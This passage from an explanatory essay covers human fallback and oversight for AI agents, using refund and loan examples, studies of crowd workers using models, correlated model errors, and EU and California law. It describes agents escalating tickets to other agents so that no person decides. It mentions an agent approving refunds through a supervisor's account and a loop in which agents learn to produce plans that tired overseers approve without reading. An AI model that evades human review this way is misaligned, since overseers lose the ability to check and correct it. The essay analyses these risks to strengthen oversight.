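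The version that could call on its user did better in both groups. Its travel plans averaged 86.7% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary assistant, when scripts checked them against constraints such as the budget and valid flight numbers. A language model gave its stories an average score of 68.4, compared with 58.6, and 20 independent raters also preferred them. The writers reported about a fifth less mental effort. The travel planners also reported less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent.

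It is hard to tell what caused the improvement. The version that could call the user also appears to have had a personal profile, a method for planning the steps and guidelines for friendly conversation, although Tang and colleagues describe the ability to call the user as the only difference between the versions. Participants credited the step-by-step guidance. A version that guided people in the same way, but without the profile or the calls, would have helped separate these effects.

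For fallback, it matters more that the person called was always the user. Participants sat at the screen ready to answer, so the experiment didn't test what happens if the person is asleep or busy with another case. They were also the only authority on where they wanted to eat and how they wanted to trade cost against comfort, so a second model could only have guessed. The results are a fairly good argument for asking people at the right moment, but they depend on answers that only the user could give. Tang and colleagues also warn that people, unlike computing resources, vary in how fast they answer, and may refuse or negotiate.

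### Agents that hire strangers

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire strangers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder Alexander Liteplo describes turning humans into API endpoints, addresses where one program can send requests to another. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can search for a person by skill or location and message them, or it can post a task with a budget and let people apply.

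RentAHuman has many sign-ups but very little evidence of completed work. Early on, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found that the site displayed more than 160,000 people and only 81 agents posting jobs. By July it reported 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000 profiles but gives no number of completed jobs.

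*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives the best independent count, based on a download of the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had arrived through an API key or MCP, the channels an agent would normally use, although a person could have used them too. The tasks had attracted 50,953 applications. Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but only two of those had a record of a hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

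Other accounts are similar. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, a researcher who downloaded the platform's unprotected data found zero bookings on every profile and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. This account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells its own AI tools, and the bookings figure may leave out tasks that people applied for. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

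Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. Artificial Studio reports that some workers paid the platform $10 a month for verification, so the revenue doesn't show that agents were hiring people.

Even a busy marketplace would be a poor fallback for the $180 refund, because a stranger hired there would have no access to the order system and no authority to spend the shop's money.

### Which benefits need people and models to be equivalent

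Two recipients have a common format if they accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of result. They are equivalent for a given type of case if a company could replace one with the other and get decisions that were about as accurate, fast and valid. Recipients can have a common format without being equivalent. For example, a function that doubles a number and one that halves it both take and return a number, so a program will run with either, but it will usually give the wrong answer with one of them.

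A common format is enough to put all unfinished work in one queue, where a manager can see it. A shared queue can also shorten waits, but only if the people working from it can take each other's cases. Suppose two supervisors each receive five cases an hour at random times and spend ten minutes on each, on average. If each has her own queue, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 50 minutes. If they share one, the wait falls to about 23 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But if one of them can approve refunds only up to $150, a $180 refund still has to wait for the other.

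Blocks sends each task in a queue to whichever person or model has capacity. If a lender registered a model under the same name as its underwriters, the model would receive almost all the cases, because it would finish each one in seconds and nearly always have capacity. Unless the lender considers the model equivalent to its underwriters, it has to assign cases by type rather than by availability.

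A shared interface can guarantee that the calling software keeps running when one worker replaces another, but the decisions will be as good only if the workers are equivalent. Blocks therefore claims too much when it writes that the interface guarantees a clean swap. A swap can silently remove a safeguard that appeared in neither the task nor the result, such as an underwriter's habit of phoning an applicant's employer. The same is true when one person replaces another. In A2H, two engineers whose cards list the same capability may differ greatly in experience.

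People and models don't have to be equivalent to be measured the same way, since the purpose is to find out how they differ. A common format produces the same log entries for both, such as when a case arrived, when it was answered and whether someone later reversed the answer. But the cases have to be comparable too. If a lender's underwriters receive only the hardest 20% of applications, their decisions may need correcting more often than the model's even if they are better at the job. The lender could send a random sample of cases to both, without showing either the other's answer, and have someone else judge the results. This would give it the two error rates it needs to decide when the model should hand over a case. A shared interface makes this easy, because the software only has to send the same task to two recipients.

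The log must also record correctly who answered. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman's field for requester type was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that had come through an API key or MCP. A lender whose log had the same fault would average the errors of people and models together, and might not notice that one of them had got worse.

With gradual automation, the model and the underwriters need to be equivalent only at the end. The lender can first run the model alongside the underwriters and ignore its answers, then let it decide a few types of case, and then more. At each step, the lender needs evidence that the model is good enough on the cases it will decide alone. Suppose the underwriters and the model are each wrong on 5% of unusual applications, with unrelated errors. For an 80% chance of showing that the model is at most two percentage points worse (with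 a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly two points worse), the lender needs about 1,470 cases that both have decided. At 200 unusual applications a month, collecting them takes more than seven months, and finding out which decisions were wrong takes further time. By the time the model takes over, the lender may want a plan for keeping its underwriters in practice, in case it needs them back.

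The last benefit is a ready route to a person when a model is unavailable. The person only has to be good enough until the model returns, not equivalent to it. A common format helps because the software can send the task to another name without any new code. But a developer who expects an answer in two seconds may have set the software to give up after thirty, and the call would then fail while the underwriter was still reading the file. So the developer has to allow for the slowest recipient from the start. The lender also needs people on duty, and underwriters who normally decide 20% of applications would suddenly receive five times as many.

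An interface that carries only a task and a result works best for cases nobody has started. To hand over a half-finished refund, developers have to add fields to the shared format for the request number and the rest of the handover note, whether the fallback is a person or a second model.

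## The case that people are a different kind of component

The lender in Blocks's example can replace an underwriter with a model without changing the rest of its software. Opponents of this idea reply that the work changes even if the software doesn't. Psychologists and engineers have argued about this since the 1950s, at first about aircraft.

### A list of what people and machines do better

In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what people should do in future air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compares people with the machines of the day on 11 points, now known as the Fitts list.

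| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
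| Judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues cautioned that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", though their list, read literally, implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The human column has since dated. An agent that examines a photograph of a broken coffee machine, for example, is already doing some of the work listed there.

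Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the method of dividing tasks by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA), rather than to particular entries in the lists. They argue that the method fails because automation changes the work that people still do: "it transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the same criticism to AI design tools. It uses "substitution myth" to mean the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the system.

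Suppose the shop's employees decide 100 refund claims a day, 80 easy ones at two minutes each and 20 hard ones at ten minutes each. That is six hours of work. If an agent handles the easy claims, it removes 80% of their cases but only 44% of their work time. The employees then decide only hard claims and no longer see ordinary breakages to compare the odd ones with. They also now have to find out what the agent has already told or paid each customer. At three minutes a claim, this takes an hour of the two hours and 40 minutes that the agent saved.

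Planners still divide work into shares. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of replacing staff with AI, assigns each employee and each AI agent a fraction of the organisation's workload. To use it, the shop's manager would have to decide whether the agent's fraction was 80% or 44%, and neither figure accounts for the new task.

The list also has defenders. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, treat it as a simple theory of which tasks companies automate, not as instructions for a designer. They think the theory holds up well, since machines mostly get the routine work while people keep diagnosis, planning and decisions. They add that theories of teamwork between people and machines don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular task. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask "How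 do we make them get along together?", but a designer can't answer that without some idea of what the machine will do. Fitts himself had doubts about the list, and De Winter and Dodou quote him in 1962 calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

For fallback, the critics have the stronger case. A list can help the shop choose which claims to give the agent, but it doesn't describe the job left to the supervisor when the agent hands one back. The 1951 report itself urged "great caution" about assuming that people could take over from a machine that had failed. Its foreword quotes a reviewer, Thomas Gordon, who warned that "the output of the human is not always simply a function of input". Blocks's example implies the opposite by putting the underwriter inside a function.

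### The same refund, sent to a person or a model

Suppose the shop's software sends the $180 refund request to a recipient called "refund-review" and gets back "approve". The answer could have come from a supervisor or a model. The table lists how they differ and what can go wrong if the software can't identify which one answered.

| | Person | Model | If the caller can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
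| Response time | Minutes to days, one case at a time | Usually seconds, many cases at once | The software gives up too early and sends the case again, so two people decide it |
| Availability | Shifts, holidays and illness | All hours, but an outage can stop every copy | The shop believes it has staff on duty at night when only a model is answering |
| Fatigue | Attention declines over a long shift | Does not tire | The shop trusts the 200th decision of a shift as much as the first |
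| Knowledge outside the message | Experience, colleagues and events at work | Training data and whatever its tools can fetch | The agent leaves out a fact that all the staff know, and a model guesses |
| Ability to refuse | Can reject the question or take it to a manager | Can refuse, depending on its training and instructions | The software records "I won't decide this" as "don't pay" |
| Legal responsibility | Can hold a post or licence and answer for a decision | Cannot; the responsibility stays with people and companies | The log appears to show a supervisor's signature that nobody gave |
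| Errors shared with the calling model | Probably fewer | Probably more, especially from the same developer | The shop counts one mistake made twice as two independent opinions |

Response time alone doesn't show whether a person or a model handled the request. An approval that arrives after four seconds may come from a model, or from a supervisor who didn't read the claim. The shop would need to know which, because it might test the model on more cases but give the supervisor fewer claims to review.

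Knowledge outside the message is easy to overlook because it never appears in the log. Fitts and his colleagues recommended that decisions go to the best-informed person, close to the source of the information. For example, a pilot knows about the ice on the wings, and a ground controller knows about the other traffic. In the shop, an employee may know that the courier dropped a pallet on Tuesday and therefore approve every claim from that delivery. A model that replaced her would not know about the pallet and would reject some of the claims.

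Models, like people, can refuse work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave online surveys to browser agents (AI systems that operate a web browser) from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. The interface therefore needs a way to decline a case, whether the recipient is a person or a model. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", a supervisor who suspects fraud and wants to call the police has to choose a button that means something else.

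The shop can give either a supervisor or a model a $200 refund limit, but it can't discipline the model or ask it to testify, and a customer can't sue the model. If the model pays a false claim, whoever set its limit is accountable for the mistake.

Shared errors matter most when the recipient is supposed to check the calling model's work. Suppose the agent and the reviewer are each wrong on 5 in every 100 refunds. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer will miss about one in 20 of the agent's mistakes, and one refund in 400 will go wrong unnoticed. If the reviewer is instead a model that repeats three of every five of the agent's mistakes, 3 refunds in 100 will go wrong unnoticed, 12 times as many. Testing the reviewer on its own would not reveal the difference, because it is wrong on 5 refunds in 100 in both cases.

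The evidence that models share errors is fairly strong, though the most striking figure is probably too high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are older models from different developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which raises the correlation. If one forecaster answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

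*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure for this purpose, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for accurate models and for pairs with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as their capability rose, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. So a company that replaces its reviewing model with a more capable one may get fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to match the agent's.

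A person isn't fully independent of the model either, since models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the topics on which human forecasters and models were biased. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five topics and could be due to chance.

### An escalation that never reached a person

The calling agent may not know that a model has taken a person's place. Pan describes such a case in *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent*.

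1. An agent's confidence fell below its threshold. It called a tool for escalating to a human, which opened a ticket, and the user read that a specialist would follow up shortly.
2. A triage agent took the ticket from the queue. It found no policy that settled the case and passed it to a specialist agent.
3. The specialist agent was unsure too. It called the tool for escalating to a human, and the case went back to the queue.

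After six months, an audit found that no person had been involved in any of the escalations in its sample. Pan names no organisation and gives no sample size, so the account is best read as an illustration. It can't show how often such loops occur.

The mechanism is plausible, though, because every part worked as its builders intended. The team that launched the escalation tool checked that tickets reached the queue, which people were answering at the time. The support team later added the triage agent to handle the volume, and judged it by how many tickets it resolved and how much staff time it saved. Neither team knew that its system depended on the other's. The calling agent couldn't detect the change either, because it received the same confirmation as before that the ticket was open.

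A limit on the number of transfers would break the loop. The internet stops loops this way: each packet of data carries a number that every router reduces by one, and the router that reduces it to zero discards the packet. Similarly, once agents have passed a ticket on twice, software could move it to a queue that only people can open. The limit would not help a customer whose ticket the triage agent had wrongly closed at its first attempt.

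Pan proposes detecting both faults by measuring the human-touch rate, the share of escalations in a given period on which a person demonstrably acted before the case was closed. A comment or status change counts if it comes from a person's account that no agent controls. It isn't enough that a person could have read the ticket.

Suppose the shop's agent escalates ten claims in a day, and all of them are closed by the end of the week.

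| Tickets | What happened | Human touch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The triage agent answered the customer and closed the ticket | No |
| 2 | A supervisor read the claim and decided | Yes |
| 1 | An employee marked it "in progress", then the specialist agent decided | Yes |
| 1 | An agent approved it through a supervisor's account | No |
| 1 | An employee commented, but only after it was closed | No |
| 1 | The system closed it after 48 hours without an answer | No |

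All ten tickets reached the queue, so the escalation success rate would be 100%. The human-touch rate is only 30%, because a person touched three of them. Even that overstates human involvement, since a person decided only two of the claims. The shop should therefore also count decisions, because an employee could raise the human-touch rate to 100% by marking every ticket "in progress".

The right target for the share of escalations that a person decides depends on why the agent escalated. If a refund is above every agent's limit, a person has to decide it, so any share below 100% means the rule was broken. If the agent was only unsure about a photograph, the shop may be happy to let a stronger model decide. A single average across both kinds of escalation would hide the over-limit refunds that no person decided.

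Checking for a loop doesn't take long. If a manager picks 30 closed escalations at random and finds no human action on any of them, she can be about 95% sure that people acted on fewer than 10% of all closed escalations.

### People who pass the question to a model

Handing work to a person doesn't guarantee human judgement, because the person may ask a model for the answer. The best measurements of this come from crowd workers, whom researchers pay small sums online to give opinions or label data. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising task used a language model.

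Xu and Malkin took newer measurements in July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the United States to answer surveys about drones and privacy, most of them for $1.25. Their software recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected a participant of using a model if the person:

- copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere
- pasted text at least once for each open question
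- admitted to using AI

On Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers, 8% of the 50 participants in the basic survey were suspected of using a model, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating didn't rule out suspected model use. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using a model when asked directly, despite a promise that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.

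These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. Their method would wrongly count someone who pasted in their own writing from another program, and would miss someone who retyped a model's answer. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. This group of workers may have been unusually bad for the platform.

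Preventing people from using models was difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they asked a group of 50 not to use AI and suspected nobody of using it, compared with four people in the basic survey. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

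Researchers who buy such answers often notice the problem, but they may be looking for the wrong signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written, and 28 of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the suspected users were no faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

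A company that relies on people as a fallback risks getting one model's opinion from several people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 16 of the 46 suspected users said they would like to have dinner with a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. AutoMan's check for agreement would fail here, because four workers who consult the same model are little better than four copies of it.

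Neither study covers employees who decide refunds or loans. A supervisor has more to lose than an anonymous worker paid $1.25, and her manager can ask her to explain a decision. But she may also have a company chatbot open, and no rule against using it. If she pastes in the case and selects what the chatbot recommends, the case will still count as decided by a person.

### What a richer interface can record

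Supporters of a shared interface can accept most of these objections and still keep it. A call doesn't have to hide the difference between a person and a model. For the $180 refund, the request could state:

- whether a person, a model or either may answer, and the refund limit they need
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers by then
- which people and agents have already handled the case

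The reply could then give:

- who answered, or which model and version, and whether a person consulted a model
- the limit that gave them authority to decide
- when they opened the case and when they answered
- a decision to approve, reject or decline the case, with a reason

Labels alone are not enough, as RentAHuman's unreliable field for requester type showed. The shop should give people and agents different login credentials and have the software check them against the request. In Pan's example, the software would have stopped the triage agent from closing or passing on a ticket reserved for a person. The ticket would have stayed in the queue until the deadline, when a manager would have received an alert. The customer would still have faced a delay, but somebody at the company would have known about it.

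With these checks, the shared interface can avoid several of the problems in the comparison. The software can wait longer for a person than for a model. The shop can see which hours its staff actually cover, and nobody can mistake a model's approval for a supervisor's. The software can also avoid sending an agent's work to a reviewing model from the same developer, which should reduce shared errors but won't eliminate them.

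An agent using a supervisor's account would still pass as a person. The shop can make this harder by requiring a fingerprint or a physical security key for each large refund. That shows that someone was present, but not that she thought about the claim. The field that records whether she consulted a model is accurate only if she answers honestly, and on Prolific nobody admitted to consulting one.

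Better records don't make people less tired or put their unwritten knowledge into the message. The log can show that a supervisor has decided sixty claims since nine o'clock, which is a reason to send the next one to somebody else who is on duty, if there is anyone. Better records also don't resolve Dekker and Woods's objection. The supervisor still gets only the hard claims, each with an agent's account of it, and recording her name and $200 limit in the interface doesn't make that job easier.

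## The case for keeping final authority with a person

A supervisor who sees only the hard claims will get some of them wrong, and a model might get fewer wrong. Many people would still give her the final decision, and their best argument doesn't depend on her being more accurate than the model.

### If the model makes fewer mistakes

Suppose that, out of 1,000 disputed refunds, the supervisor would decide 50 wrongly and a model 30. If only accuracy matters, the model should decide. Supporters of human authority can accept both figures but argue that a decision also needs someone whom the customer can question, who can depart from the rule, and who has to answer for the result. On this view, having that person justifies the 20 extra errors.

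A person with final authority can depart from a rule when a case calls for it. If a shop accepts claims for 30 days and a customer reports a broken coffee machine on day 37 because she has been in hospital, a supervisor can make an exception. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticises oversight rules but sets out the case for this discretion: rules deal with categories, and justice sometimes requires attention to the individual. A model could also read the hospital letter and make the exception. But an instruction to waive the deadline for illness is only a longer rule, and it would not cover the next customer, who is late because of a bereavement. If the shop instead tells the model to waive the deadline whenever that seems fair, a customer it refuses has nobody to argue with about what is fair. Human discretion also has drawbacks,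 since another supervisor might have refused the same customer, and officials can use it to favour people they like.

People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, so the argument about questioning is weaker than it seems. The more reliable difference between people and models is that a court can punish the supervisor for lying about her reasons.

Responsibility doesn't always require a person in each decision either. If the model wrongly refuses a $60 refund for a kettle, the customer can pursue the shop, and a late refund mostly fixes the harm. Money is a much poorer remedy for a lost job or months without income. *Computer Says No!* (Elyounes, 2021) examines a Michigan system that could cut a person's unemployment benefits for suspected fraud without an official deciding. The state agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93%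 of them. With that many errors, almost any official would have been more accurate, so the case supports the arguments from both accuracy and responsibility and can't be used to separate them.

A person can also keep final authority without deciding everything. Suppose the model decides all 1,000 claims and refuses 200, and 50 of those customers ask for a person. The supervisor then reviews only those 50 cases, and unhappy customers have someone to argue with. But this does nothing for customers who give up or don't know they can ask. It also misses refunds that the model wrongly paid, because no one will appeal those.

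### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. That category probably includes the lender's model in Blocks's example but not the shop's refund agent.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, they must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

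- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A lender could let its model refuse applicants on its own, provided that an employee could monitor, override and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

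The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is helping to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

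Companies may find it easier to document this authority than to grant it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. But a chart doesn't show whether an underwriter can overturn a refusal without first getting her manager's approval.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, postponed both.

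| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore install a model in November 2027 and run it for years without either article applying, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

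### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example, but refusing a $180 refund probably isn't significant enough.

The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A lender that relies on either of these exceptions can let its model refuse applicants, but it needs somebody who can reconsider the refusals.

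Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the right would be worth very little if a lender could avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". Green quotes guidance from European data protection regulators that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The British regulator took the same view of decisions that somebody has merely "rubber-stamped".

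SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This applies even when a bank employee formally makes the decision, if she nearly always follows the score.

Article 22 gives applicants a right to contest a decision only if it was solely automated, so they lose that right once a person is meaningfully involved. An applicant refused by an overworked underwriter who was meaningfully involved may therefore have weaker rights under Article 22 than one refused by a model alone.

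California has adopted a similar test for employment. SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Business groups objected to the law's broad definitions and undefined standards. They have a point about the standards, since European regulators have had to explain for years what "solely" means.

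### Laws that let customers reach a person

California's AB 1609 is meant to help customers who can't get past a chatbot. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls this "chatbot purgatory" and considers it especially harmful in disputes over payments, debts and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, businesses with national revenue above $500 million must offer a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Connecting the customer to another model doesn't meet the requirement, because the bill defines a customer service agent as a natural person, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis written before the bill passed.

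Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation of California's chatbot law and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under the law, but the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes that they may be able to cite a violation in a claim under the state's unfair competition law. According to the same article, the law excuses delays caused by system outages. Customers therefore have the weakest claim to a person when the agent is offline, which is when they need one most.

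Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) lists no duty to give the person who takes over any power. A large retailer could connect a customer within four minutes to an employee who can't approve more than $100 and who reads her the same policy as the chatbot. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed deadline would push employees to end calls early to reach the next customer, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. This seems likely wherever a company meets the deadline without hiring anyone.

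Other rights are narrower or still pending. According to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, California's AB 578 gives customers of food delivery platforms access to a person when automation can't solve their problem. The law has been in force since January 2026. PYMNTS reports that New York City has proposed a rule requiring businesses to offer a single button or command to reach a person. A bill in the US Congress would require companies to transfer customers from an automated system to a person on request. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance gives consumers a right to human intervention if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. It has applied since June 2026.

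### Why agents need watching while they work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseers have to judge an agent's actions as they happen and be able to step in. Developers build agents to handle situations nobody has specified, so they can't list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing long sequences is also too expensive for most companies that use agents. Checking only the finished result misses some errors, and by then the agent may have deleted a file or paid the wrong customer.

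Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents make oversight harder. The person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, and wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its explanations may not reflect what drove its actions. After enough approval prompts, the user stops reading them. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the user may, with long use, also lose the skill to judge the work.

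Their most original concern is a feedback loop:

1. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well.
2. The developer records the approval as a success and uses it to train or evaluate the next version.
3. The new version produces plans that are smoother and easier to skim.
4. Users look even less closely at these plans, and approve more of them.

A developer could start this loop without intending to weaken oversight, by treating approval as a sign of quality. However, Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential. Their position paper draws on existing research, reports no new experiment, and presents no data from a deployed agent that went through all four steps. The second step also depends on what the developer records. If users' later corrections count as well as their approvals, a smooth but wrong plan would score badly.

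They recommend changing both the software and the overseer's working conditions. The supervisor might write down her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that its suggestion doesn't influence hers. If she writes "offer a repair" and the agent proposes a refund, she has a reason to look at the claim again. The software could check the order number and the refund limit automatically, and give her a finished group of related actions to review together instead of prompting her about each one. The shop could limit the length of her sessions, have her decide some claims without the agent, and make sure nobody reviews work they benefit from approving.

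Managers could also watch for signs that a supervisor has stopped paying attention, such as reviews that get shorter while her approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that the measures may stop working once they become targets. For example, a supervisor who knows her reviews are timed can leave a claim open while she does something else.

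They reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase trust that the agent hasn't earned.

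### How an oversight rule can make things worse

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to repair human oversight, but Green is more sceptical. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He thinks the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can do this oversight.

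If he is right, such a rule can do harm as well as fail to help. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a fraud detector that often accuses innocent people. An oversight rule lets the office reply that a caseworker reviews every accusation, when it would otherwise have to defend the detector. Critics may then accept a tool that they would have stopped. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article in which Green extends the warning to human involvement that policymakers call meaningful.

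The rule also makes it easy to blame the caseworker. If she approves a false accusation, the office and the company that built the detector can both say that she made the final decision, even if she had two minutes and saw only a score. She is then held responsible for a system that she didn't choose and can't change.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how blame can fall on the overseer. A self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that mostly works. The crash isn't a pure example, because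 the driver could have braked. An employee who has to clear 300 refunds in an eight-hour shift has a much better excuse, with only 96 seconds for each.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. A public body should have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification.

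If supporters of human authority want to keep the caseworker because claimants need someone who can hear them and make exceptions, evidence that she misses errors doesn't defeat their argument. But the office then can't also list her as a safeguard against errors, and if she has no time to hear anyone, neither reason holds. Removing the oversight rule in Article 26 would also mean that a caseworker whose manager tells her never to contradict the system could no longer point to a law that says she must have authority.

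### Testing oversight before relying on it

For a company, the most useful part of Green's proposal is the demand for evidence, some of which is cheap to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest canaries, known errors that the company plants in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The shop might insert invented claims with a duplicate payment or a photograph of a different machine, and have the software block any payment on them.

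If the supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the shop can be 95% confident that she catches at least 72% of such errors. To be equally confident that she catches at least 90%, the shop would need to plant 29 errors and she would have to catch every one. At two a day, that takes three working weeks. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and the shop can't plant a kind of mistake it hasn't thought of.

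The shop should run the test at the pace and hours of a normal shift, and repeat it after the agent has been right for several months, when the supervisor's attention is likely to be lower. If she fails, the shop could send her fewer claims, lower the agent's refund limit or add an automatic check for the errors she missed, all of which are better than telling her to concentrate. If none of these changes works, the shop shouldn't count her approval as protection against the agent's errors.

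Planted errors show whether she notices a mistake, but the shop also needs to know whether her working conditions allow her to act on it.

| Condition | A sign that it is missing | How the shop could check |
|---|---|---|
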